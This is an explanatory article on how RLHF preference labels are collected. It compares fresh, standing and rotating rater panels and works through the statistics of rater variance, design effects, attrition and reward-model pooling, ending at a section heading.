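# Fresh and repeated raters in human feedback collection, and what each design misses

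## How preference labels are collected, and from whom

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to human judgement after its initial training. In that initial training, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, including harmful and useless writing, which it tends to reproduce unless developers intervene. In RLHF, developers intervene by showing people a prompt with two possible responses and asking them to pick the better one. These people are raters, also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, and each recorded choice is a preference label.

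Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the rest of the process in four steps. Raters rank responses. Where several people judged the same response, developers combine their judgements, for instance by majority. They then train a reward model, a second model that can score any response, including those no rater saw. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same kind of labels.

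Anyone collecting preference labels must first decide whom to ask and whether to ask the same people again. This choice affects how noisy the reward model is and what researchers can learn from the labels about differences between people. It also affects the raters, who may judge differently after a thousand comparisons than they did on the first one.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses into ratings:

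P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that a rater will pick A about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

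Training works in the opposite direction, from known labels to unknown scores. It starts with poor scores and penalizes each prediction by −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. If 69 of 100 labels favour A, the total penalty is lowest when the difference between the scores is ln(69/31), which is 0.8 again. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic checked whether such probabilities match real choices. The match was very good for a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements was slightly under-confident.

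Very different groups of raters can produce the same preference probability. A probability of 0.69 fits a group in which each rater would pick A about 69 times in 100 if they could see the pair afresh each time, but it fits equally well a group in which 69 people in 100 always pick A and the other 31 always pick B. The formula has no term for the individual rater, so both groups produce the same reward model.

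### Three designs

With fresh raters, the organizers recruit new people for each collection round, and each person takes part in one session. A standing panel keeps the same people over many sessions with no planned end. In a rotating panel, each person stays for a fixed number of rounds, and the organizers replace a share of the panel each round. For example, if a panel has 400 people who each serve four rounds, 100 leave and 100 join each round. National labour-force surveys commonly use rotating panels.

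The choice between fresh and repeated raters depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so it makes sense to choose people who reproduce that judgement. They may supply evidence, either as experts on a factual matter or as a sample of what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own to settle how a system behaves, which Coyne says requires both the developer's consent and a random or representative selection of the population. Coyne does not discuss how long raters should stay, but the first role seems to favour a standing panel, since training people to think like the designers takes time. A standing panel suits the third role poorly, because a representative sample that has spent six months reading guidelines is probably no longer very representative.

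### Kinds of repetition

"Repeated raters" can mean several things, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

One person may give several labels in a single sitting. Visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing anonymous models, can vote, ask a follow-up question and vote again. LMArena (2025) found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. For part of its analysis, the company used only the first vote of each session so that a long conversation would not count more than a short one.

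The same person may also return for several sessions, days or months apart. This design, called a panel, lets researchers track how a person changes, but the person need not see any item twice.

Showing one person the same comparison twice is different and much rarer. A person's retest agreement is how often their answers to the two showings match. Most apparent repeats in large voting logs are not the same comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found 3,437 cases in which one voter code judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. Visitors to the site write their own prompts, so the responses would normally differ.

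Other datasets contain several people's judgments of the same comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two of them: MultiPref, with four raters for each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Such data can be used to measure how much raters disagree with each other, but not how often one rater would answer differently if asked again.

### What goes into one label

A label can come out the way it does for four reasons. Write the pull towards response A as a sum:

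pull towards A = responses + taste + reaction + occasion

The rater picks A when the sum is above zero. The first term is the effect of the two responses that all raters share, for example because B contains an obvious error. Taste is the rater's stable lean across many comparisons, such as towards short answers or towards whichever response is on the left. The reaction is specific to this rater and this item, as when a nurse comparing two answers about insulin notices something that others miss. The occasion covers anything that would differ if the same rater saw the same comparison on another day, such as mood, fatigue or a misclick.

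Suppose the responses themselves contribute +1.0 in favour of A, the rater's dislike of long answers contributes −1.5 because A is long, and a detail that appeals to this rater in particular contributes +0.1. These stable contributions add up to −0.4. If the rater's choices vary between occasions in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, this person picks A with probability σ(−0.4), about 40% of the time, although the responses on their own favour A. A single label from this person doesn't show that probability or the contributions behind it.

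When many fresh raters each give one label, a developer sees only the total disagreement. If seven of ten people choose A in a comparison, the labels don't show how much of the split comes from taste, reaction or occasion. Collecting more labels per person helps, provided that they come with a rater identifier, a code that links all labels from one person. Twenty labels from one session will show that a rater leans towards short answers, but not whether the lean is lasting, because impatience that afternoon would look just like a taste for brevity.

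A standing panel can help separate a rater's taste from temporary impatience, since taste should persist from session to session and impatience should not. But if the whole panel grows stricter over six months, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the raters' tenure (how many sessions or labels they have completed) or something that happened to everyone during that time. In a rotating panel, newcomers and veterans judge the same comparisons in the same round, so comparing their labels can show the effect of tenure, as long as the people who stayed resemble those who left.

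None of the three designs can measure a rater's reaction to a particular item unless the organizers show that rater the same comparison again. Fresh raters can see a repeat only within their one session, when they may remember their first answer, while panel members can see it weeks later.

In many collections, raters write their own prompts. This makes the conversations natural, but it means only one person judges each comparison. Each label therefore combines the effect of the responses with that rater's individual reaction, and only a reward model's estimates from similar prompts can separate the two.

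### Who the raters have been

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, came close to using a pure standing panel. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It screened candidates partly on agreement with its own researchers' labels, which Coyne would call extension. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. There were about 33,000 training prompts, which averages more than 800 rankings per person if the whole team shared the work. The pairs from one ranking are far from independent. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so OpenAI processed all pairs from one prompt together instead. OpenAI also hired a second group whose labels it kept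 out of training. Members of this group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% within the main team. These rates are reassuring about the task, but they don't show how often the two groups agreed with each other. OpenAI did not release the rankings.

Anthropic's collection of the same year began as an open call and turned into a panel. The company invited workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to chat with its models and choose the better response at every turn. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic reviewed their dialogues, chose a group of "select" workers based on their writing, and kept working with them throughout the project. It also hired workers through Upwork. The dataset's three parts contain about 162,000 comparisons in total. If the 80% share held across all three, each of the 20 supplied about 6,500 labels on average. These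 workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on average.

The pool also changed as the project went on, which made results harder to compare. The ratings of Anthropic's models were closer together than in an earlier experiment. The researchers attributed this mainly to a different way of sampling responses, but added that the mix of workers might have changed, or that the workers' expectations might have shifted because they had mostly been chatting with better models by then. Distinguishing between these last two explanations requires labels linked to individual workers.

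PRISM, a dataset from 2023, is the clearest case of fresh raters with identifiers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Each person filled in a survey, then held about six conversations with language models and rated the responses on a sliding scale. Researchers can convert these ratings into preferences. A pseudonymous code links each of the 68,371 ratings to a profile of the rater. The codes were useful when Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants after two years.

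Meta's Community Alignment dataset has more labels per person than PRISM, with a median of 67 comparisons per rater against 19. For the dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour. They collected 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare people on identical items, which they can't do with PRISM or Anthropic's data. Zhang and colleagues call theirs the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap. That seems too strong, because MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had several raters per pair the year before, though far fewer people judged each item in those datasets.

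Public voting sites are the hardest to classify because they mix fresh and repeated raters. One such site, LMArena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, but the votes are very unevenly spread. Chen and colleagues counted 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter codes in the public log up to August 2024. Among votes on pairs of models that never changed, the most active 1% of codes cast 22%, and the 6% of codes that appeared over at least a month cast 29%. The crowd therefore contains an unplanned standing panel that supplies a quarter or more of the data. The codes are imperfect because the site derives them from network addresses, so two colleagues in one office may share a code, and one person with a phone and a laptop may have two.

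| Collection | Raters | Labels per rater | Identifiers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | about 40 | on average over 800 rankings, each worth 6 to 36 pairs | no |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 general and 28 select workers in its demographic table | about 6,500 for the 20 most active (estimate) | no |
| PRISM, 2023 | 1,500 | median 19 comparisons | yes |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | median 67 comparisons | yes |
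| Chatbot Arena log, 2023–24 | 491,867 voter codes | average 3.7 votes | yes, from network addresses |

Arena has since become less open about which votes come from the same person. A 2023 release of 33,000 Arena conversations included an anonymized user code. The key fields LMArena listed for its 2025 release of about 140,000 conversations include a code for the session and each vote's position in it, but nothing that links one session to another. The site has also grown, collecting over 82 million votes by mid-2026, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*.

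### How laboratories staff the work now

Much less is public about the labels behind today's commercial models. The fullest account is *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, a researcher who has bought such data. Laboratories mostly buy labels through vendors, who employ professional workforces and schedule them weeks ahead. A typical contract lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers use the early batches to calibrate the instructions, and discard a larger share of them than of later batches. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data together with the collection methods, and the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems is unknown.

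A vendor that delivers labels weekly could be using any of the three designs. It may assign the same 50 people to every batch or a different 50 each week, and a buyer without rater identifiers could hardly tell which. Professional staffing and a calibration period suggest, but don't establish, that many raters stay for at least the length of a contract.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with three to five people judging each pair of responses. Before publication, NVIDIA's team averaged the three labels that agreed best for each pair and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This is sensible for a developer who wants one clean signal, but it removes much of the evidence on whether people differ in taste, because it treats dissenting labels as errors.

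### A budget of 12,000 labels

A developer who can pay for 12,000 preference labels could ask 40 people for 300 each, 4,000 people for three each, or 12,000 people for one each. The smallest group is the same size as InstructGPT's labeling team, and three labels per person is close to the average on Chatbot Arena. None of the collections in the table comes near one label per person.

At two minutes a label, the judging takes 400 hours whether 40, 4,000 or 12,000 people do it. The time spent on instructions varies much more. If each newcomer needs ten minutes to read them, 40 people take less than seven hours in total, 4,000 take about 670 hours, and 12,000 take 2,000 hours, five times as long as the judging itself. But with only 40 people, each supplies 2.5% of the reward model's training labels, including any that reflect unusual tastes. The noise this adds can be calculated, and it depends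 on how strongly people differ.

The options also differ in how well they let a developer check whether raters are consistent. With 300 labels per person, a developer can use 30 of them to repeat comparisons the rater saw weeks earlier and still collect 10,800 labels on new comparisons in total. With three labels per person, one repeat each uses a third of the labels and has to come within minutes of the original. With one label per person, repeats are impossible.

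## How the number of raters affects noise and bias in a reward model

Suppose the developer with 12,000 labels wants to know how often future users would choose the longer of two equally good responses. A reward model learns this taste from its training labels even if no one asks about it, and training then pushes the language model towards longer or shorter answers to match. The same arithmetic applies to any taste that raters carry from one comparison to the next, such as a liking for bullet points.

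### Two kinds of noise

Each rater has a personal rate of picking the longer response, such as 70% for one person and 45% for another. The variance of these rates around the population average is the between-rater variance, τ². A rater's single labels also vary around their personal rate, since someone with a rate of 70% still picks the shorter response 30% of the time. The average of this variance across raters is the within-rater variance, σ².

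If one rater gives m labels, averaging them cuts the scatter to σ²/m. It does nothing about the distance between that rater and the population, so one rater's average has variance τ² + σ²/m. If the developer recruits R such raters independently, the average over all of them has

variance = τ²/R + σ²/(Rm)

Any additional label reduces the second term, because Rm is the total number of labels. Only additional people reduce the first.

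A more convenient form uses the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in labels that is due to stable differences between raters: ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). If V is the total variance of a single label, then τ² = ρV and σ² = (1 − ρ)V, and the formula becomes

variance = V/(Rm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

V/(Rm) is what the variance would be if each label came from a different person. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which variance grows because labels from the same rater are correlated. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

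When each person gives one label, the design effect is 1, and the variance of the average yes-or-no vote is p(1 − p) divided by the number of raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to predict how people split on a comparison, uses this case to show that the average of several raters' votes is an unbiased training target.

### What 12,000 labels are worth

If ρ = 0.05 and the population picks the longer response 60% of the time, a single label has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between raters account for 5% of that, or 0.012, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A typical rater therefore picks the longer response between 49% and 71% of the time, which is not an extreme range.

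| Design | Design effect | Worth in independent labels | Standard error of the 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, 300 labels each | 15.95 | about 752 | 1.8 points |
| 4,000 people, 3 labels each | 1.10 | about 10,900 | 0.47 points |
| 12,000 people, 1 label each | 1.00 | 12,000 | 0.45 points |

The 40 raters do as much judging as the 12,000 but provide about 6% as much information on this question. Increasing the number of raters from 4,000 to 12,000 adds very little information but triples the total time spent reading instructions.

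More labels from the same 40 raters would barely help. As m grows, the value of their labels approaches that of R/ρ = 800 independent labels, and it has already reached 752. If these raters pick the longer response 62% of the time on average, a million more labels from them would measure that 62% very precisely. But it could easily differ from the population's rate by two points, because the average preference of 40 randomly chosen people has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the panel favors length more than the population does, the reward model will score long responses too highly.

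The gap between the designs widens over time. If 40 people give 300 labels each in every one of ten rounds, each design collects 120,000 labels. With a standing panel of the same 40 people, those labels are worth about 795 independent ones. With fresh raters in each round, 400 people take part and the labels are worth about 7,500. With a rotating panel that replaces ten people per round, so that each stays for up to four rounds, they are worth about 2,250. The standing panel's error also looks more like bias than noise, since the same lean returns in every round and repeating the collection won't reveal it.

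These figures assume that everyone does the same amount of work. If rater i supplies a share wᵢ of the labels, the first term of the variance becomes τ² times the sum of the squared shares. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. Their squared shares add up to at least 0.032, and 1/0.032 is about 31. The noise from differences in taste was therefore at least as high as it would have been with 31 equally busy raters, no matter how many people supplied the other 20%.

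### When the same few people are enough

The same group of raters can have a high ρ on one question and a ρ near zero on another. If response B contains a plain arithmetic error, nearly everyone prefers A, and the rare dissenting labels are mostly slips that any rater could make, so 40 raters are about as good as 12,000. A rater's taste can also cancel out, as when a rater who favours the response on the left has no effect on the average score of a model whose responses appear on the left half the time.

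Asking raters to choose between two responses instead of scoring them removes differences in generosity, because a rater who would add a point to both responses still makes the same choice. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements in both forms and found that raters used a five-point scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one person gave the lowest or highest possible score 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. Rankings from pairwise choices agreed slightly better across raters than rankings from scores, with correlations to the group's consensus of 0.78 to 0.92 for choices and 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Choices still reflect biases in what raters prefer, such as a strong preference for long answers.

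Developers seldom know ρ in advance. With 40 raters, 12,000 labels are worth about 3,000 independent labels if ρ is 0.01 and fewer than 200 if it is 0.2. With 4,000 raters, they are worth about 11,800 and 8,600 respectively. One reason to recruit many raters is therefore to make the effective number of labels depend less on how much raters differ, which developers don't know beforehand.

### How large the effect is in real data

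A very small panel of raters can badly misestimate how much people prefer longer responses. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers score how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, which gave 6,960 judgements. A pooled analysis found that each additional emoji raised the score by 0.159 points, with a standard error of 0.015. When estimated separately for each rater, the effect was 0.085, −0.024 and 0.329. If the raters are treated as a sample of three people, the average effect is 0.13 with a standard error of about 0.10, seven times the pooled one. Even with plenty of data on these three people, the judgements provide almost no information about Bangla speakers in general.

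The ranking of the eight models was just as fragile. Sadab and Sakhawat found 19 significant differences among the 28 pairs of models with the usual test, but none with a test that treated the raters as a sample from a larger population. They also calculated that a ranking with a reliability of 0.8 would require 27 raters at 290 sentences, and that no number of sentences would be enough with only three raters.

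*Who and What?* (2026) reanalyzes POPQUORN, a set of crowdsourced text ratings that records who the raters were. The original analysis allowed for differences between items but not between raters, so it in effect counted each person's repeated answers as if they came from many different people. Adding a term for each rater raised the standard error of the baseline score from 0.053 to 0.180, which multiplies the variance by about 11.6 (the design effect). In the original analysis, Black raters had seemed to give scores 0.18 points higher than the comparison group, with strong statistical support. With the rater term, the estimate barely moved, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, so chance could easily explain the difference.

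Ignoring raters also makes experiments seem to need fewer ratings than they do. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between a good model and a worse one by resampling real ratings. In one dataset, people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. Detecting the worse model by its accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches, but 2,500 when it kept each batch together with the people who had judged it. For some other measures, keeping the batches together only doubled the number of ratings needed.

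These design effects do not apply directly to preference labels, because the raters gave scores or categories, which depend on how generous or strict each rater is. The results do show that stable differences between raters can cause most of the error in ordinary crowdsourced data.

### Testing a reward model on people it has never seen

Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside a random share of the labels and checking how many of them the model predicts correctly. With a small panel, the same people then appear in both training and the test, so a model that has learned the panel's preference for long answers scores well because of it. Setting aside all the labels from some of the raters avoids this.

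*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes a test of reward models on unfamiliar raters. The researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of people in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of people in the group left out. Since guessing gets 50%, the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing when the raters were unfamiliar. The researchers called this a small decrease, which seems fair, but all five groups worked on the same project and followed the same instructions. A bias that all the groups shared would have raised the models' accuracy in both tests.

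The separate group of labelers whose work OpenAI kept out of training is a slightly tougher check, because they had not taken the screening test. They too preferred every InstructGPT model to GPT-3 by a wide margin. But the margin was so wide that raters with quite different tastes would probably have agreed, and both groups came from the same vendors.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found much larger losses in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, which studied datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. On OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 science questions by 84 writers, they tested a language model on questions from five different groups of five writers each. When the training data contained nothing by the writers of the test questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others.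 On MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples, the largest drop was about five points.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the new writers had simply written harder questions. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training data. If the questions were just hard, this should have changed little. Accuracy instead rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had needed to see that person's habits. They concluded that test data should come from people who contributed nothing to the training data.

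A written question reveals much more of its author's style than a choice between A and B does, so a 23-point loss is unlikely in ordinary preference data. The risk is greater when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did. A reward model could then learn to associate a prolific worker's writing style with that worker's preferences, and it would look more accurate than it is if the test set also included that worker's prompts.

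In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) ran a test with far more people, training a reward model on the choices of 1,113 PRISM participants and testing it on 278 others. The model predicted 64.0% of the new participants' choices. This doesn't show that the model is worse than InstructGPT's reward models, because OpenAI had screened and coached its labelers, while PRISM's participants followed their own views. We also can't tell how much the change of people lowered accuracy. Each PRISM participant rates their own conversations, so new people also bring new prompts.

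### Which items one person should judge

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to divide work among professional translators who mark errors in machine translations. Three translators had judged every output, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings. They measured how often a second study replicated the first, meaning that every significant difference between two translation systems in the first study had the same direction in the second.

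Their clearest result was that one person should judge all the systems' outputs for a given document. In the English-German data, this roughly doubled the chance of a successful replication compared with assigning translations without this rule. A strict rater who sees every system's version of a document lowers all the systems' scores equally. In a single pairwise comparison, and in InstructGPT's rankings, one person already judges all the outputs being compared. A developer who compares three models by giving each pair to different people loses part of this benefit.

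Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, but their evidence for this is mixed. Studies with balanced workloads were more repeatable in the English-German data. In the English-Chinese data, where raters agreed well on the overall ranking of systems but poorly on single documents, very unbalanced studies were more repeatable. Six or seven raters per language pair are too few to settle whether equal workloads make rankings more repeatable, and a repeatable ranking can still be wrong.

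Riley and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, rating n documents once each gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This finding concerns the number of ratings per item, not the number of raters. The pool of translators was the same size in both designs, so a second rating brought no new people into the study. Giving 12,000 comparisons to 12,000 different people would still mean one rating per item. One rating per item probably suits reward models too, since they learn from patterns across many prompts, although the study tested only the ranking of translation systems.

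### How many raters one comparison needs

A developer who wants a dependable verdict on each single comparison, for instance to build a test set, needs several raters per item. The standard formula starts from r, the correlation between two raters' scores for the same item, and gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Researchers often call r an intraclass correlation, which is confusing because ρ in the design effect has the same name. Here r measures how similar different people's scores are for one item, and a high value is good, whereas ρ measures how similar one person's labels are across items, and a high value is bad.

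Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured rater reliability on 100 conversations from PRISM. After exclusions, 94 of their 106 recruits remained, and each rated responses to up to 20 prompts on a sliding scale. Some read the responses and others heard them in a synthetic voice. Reliability for one rater was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. With about nine raters, it rose to 0.74 and 0.81. By a common convention, reliability above 0.5 is moderate and above 0.75 is good. Three or four raters were enough for moderate reliability, while nine were enough for good reliability with audio but fell just short with text.

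Because r depends on how much the items differ, nine is not a general rule. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, used a pilot on 30 drawings to choose 12 ratings per drawing on each question. It cites an earlier collection of drawings in which r was 0.39 for creativity. At that level, eight raters give a reliability of 0.84, and five would pass 0.75. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by leading models. The stories were so close in quality that averages over five readers had a reliability of only about 0.27. That implies an r of about 0.07, which would require roughly 40 readers to reach 0.75. All seven students still agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better.

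It therefore makes sense to assign more raters to close comparisons. Broukhim and colleagues found that AI ratings can help identify them. When the AI scores for two responses were far apart, a single human rating matched the whole panel's winner on 76% to 78% of prompts. When the scores were close, it matched about half the time, no better than chance.

Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item than Riley and colleagues do. The difference seems to come mainly from their data and research questions. On conversations rated for safety, the cheapest adequate designs used 40 to 100 responses per item. On the social media comments, one response per item was enough for accuracy, but measures of how opinions split generally needed more, because a single label can't show a split.

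### Who takes the work, and who stays

So far the raters have been a random sample of the population that matters. In practice they are the people who saw the task, accepted it and passed any screening. If their average taste differs from that of future users, the expected squared error is

bias² + τ²/R + σ²/(Rm)

and more raters from the same source leave the first term where it was. Suppose users pick the longer response 60% of the time and people who accept rating work pick it 64% of the time. Then 12,000 fresh raters give an answer that is typically off by four points. An unbiased sample of 40 people would be off by less than two, even though its labels are worth so much less in the table above.

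Screening raters can increase bias while making the data look less noisy. If a developer keeps only raters who agree with its researchers, disagreement and ρ will fall, which lowers the design effect, but the raters' average taste will move towards the researchers'. That shift is a problem if the raters are supposed to represent the public, but not if their job is to extend the designers' judgement. Anthropic instead chose its select workers by their writing, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. This avoids rewarding agreement directly, but skilled writers may have distinctive tastes.

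Selection continues after hiring, because some workers leave and a minority of them do most of the work. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) followed thousands of Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions about them or checked other people's answers. In each of the three tasks, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work. On the largest task, the top 1% (about 27 of 2,674 workers) averaged 5,455 assignments each and did nearly a quarter of the work. Around 10% of workers were still active in the final week.

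The workers who stayed differed as a group from all those who had joined. Hata and colleagues wrote to the 815 people who had completed at least 100 assignments. Of the 305 who replied, almost 73% were women, and the group was older than the site's workers in general. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly varied the quality they required to accept work. Workers below the threshold tended to leave, while the rest carried on as before. A panel's average quality can therefore rise even if no individual improves, and in fact the accuracy of long-serving workers hardly changed over time. In preference work, raters are often checked by their agreement with a reference answer, so a strict threshold would probably drive out people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

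Many repeated raters can drop out even within two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, paid people $12 an hour to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions with at most three days between them. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks. Only 404 of these completed three or more sessions, 318 completed at least four, and 132 completed all five. The researchers analysed the 404, so their findings on how often people change their answers describe only the third of attentive participants who returned at least twice.

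Who leaves matters more than how many leave. Suppose the third of raters who stay pick the longer response 66% of the time and the others pick it 57% of the time. The panel's average rises from 60% to 66% when the others leave, though nobody has changed their mind. The organizers can see this difference if they recorded everyone's answers in the first session. It is harder to tell whether taking part has also changed the people who stayed, a problem that survey researchers have studied for decades.

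### Fresh raters with long experience

Recruiting new people for each round avoids attrition between rounds, but the new people may have done similar work for someone else. *Online panels in social science research* notes that some Mechanical Turk workers have taken part in dozens or even hundreds of studies. It also describes a standard recruiting rule that requires workers to have a 95% approval rating and at least 100 completed tasks. Researchers use this rule to get careful workers, but it also excludes all true beginners, so tenure on a new project is a poor measure of a worker's experience.

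In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) had the same people complete 12 psychological experiments twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The measured effects were markedly smaller the second time. The drop was greatest for people who saw a different version of the experiment the second time, perhaps because they could compare it with the version they remembered. A rater who has already judged chatbots for another company may likewise apply that company's idea of a good answer, though these experiments didn't test that.

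*Tapped out or barely tapped?* urges some caution about the worry. Experienced workers do score higher on a well-known reasoning test, but the article found few studies showing that earlier exposure changed how people on Mechanical Turk behaved. Preference labeling also differs from psychological experiments, which often depend on participants not knowing the study's purpose. Someone who has compared chatbot answers before can still say sincerely which of two new ones is better.

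*Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, a note from the Association for Psychological Science, reports the experimenters' advice to track people's participation history where possible. A developer can do this within one project by giving each rater an identifier, which also makes it possible to keep earlier raters out of a fresh round. The identifier doesn't cover work for other companies, so the developer would have to ask new recruits how much rating they have done and compare the labels of those with and without experience.

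## What one label per person cannot reveal about differences between people

Suppose 70% of the labels on one comparison favour response A. Every rater might pick A with probability 0.7, or 70% of raters might always pick A while the other 30% never do. With one label per person, adding more raters wouldn't help distinguish these two cases.

Two labels per person would help, as long as the first answer doesn't influence the second. In the wavering population, a rater picks A twice with probability 0.49 and B twice with probability 0.09, so 58% of people give the same answer both times, compared with everyone in the divided population. Ten people are usually enough to tell the two populations apart, because all ten would repeat their answer only about 0.4% of the time in the wavering population.

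Most real populations probably lie somewhere in between. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to measure where. If p is one person's probability of picking A, then

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = 2 × variance of p

Two people drawn from either population disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In the wavering population, one person's two answers also disagree 42% of the time, so the between-rater variance τ² is zero. In the divided population, one person's two answers never disagree, so τ² is 0.21. Here τ² applies to a single comparison rather than a general taste.

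Repeated labels cannot distinguish people who are indifferent from people whose real preferences change from moment to moment. Suppose 40% of people firmly prefer A and the other 60% see no difference but must choose, so they pick at random. This also gives A 70% of the votes. Asking everyone twice would reveal that 60% have no steady preference, but not why. Adding a "no preference" button would identify the indifferent people. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a developer should respond differently in each case: average out the noise if people waver, consider personalised models if they are divided, and ask a better question if they are indifferent. In their simulations, a rule based only on single forced choices picked the right response about as often as chance.

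### How pooling shrinks reward differences

Differences between people distort the average that a reward model learns, so they matter even to a developer who wants one model for everybody.

Suppose half of the raters score A three points above B and the other half score it one point below. The average difference is 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula would turn into a 73% share for A. But the first half choose A with probability σ(3), or 95%, and the second half with probability σ(−1), or 27%, so A's actual share is 61%. A reward model trained on these labels learns a difference of 0.45, less than half the true average. This happens because the curve flattens at larger differences, so going from 1 to 3 raises a person's probability of choosing A by only 22 points, while going from 1 to −1 lowers it by 46.

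The amount of shrinkage depends on how preferences are spread. If individual differences follow a bell curve with the same average of 1 and standard deviation of 2, A gets 64.8% of the votes and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.61.

The reward model shrinks differences between responses more where people disagree more, which can change the ranking of responses in a way that uniform shrinking would not. Suppose everyone scores response X exactly 1.0 above a standard answer, while response Y scores 1.3 above it on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Pooled labels place X 1.0 above the standard answer and Y about 0.79 above it, so X ranks higher despite its lower average.

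Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe this distortion as a weighting of people. They assume that the differences between responses follow a bell curve and that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the responses' features. Standard training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which the people with the firmest preferences count least. Each person's weight depends on the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they pick response A over response B. On a given comparison, this variance is 0.25 for someone who picks A half the time and about 0.05 for someone who picks it 95% of the time.

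In the starkest example, 70% of people like an option by 1 point and 30% dislike it by 10 points. The average reward is −2.3, but 51% of the labels still favour the option. If the 30% dislike it by 100 points instead, the average falls to −29.3 but the labels hardly change, because those people were already voting against it almost every time.

### Why the pooled ranking follows the Borda count

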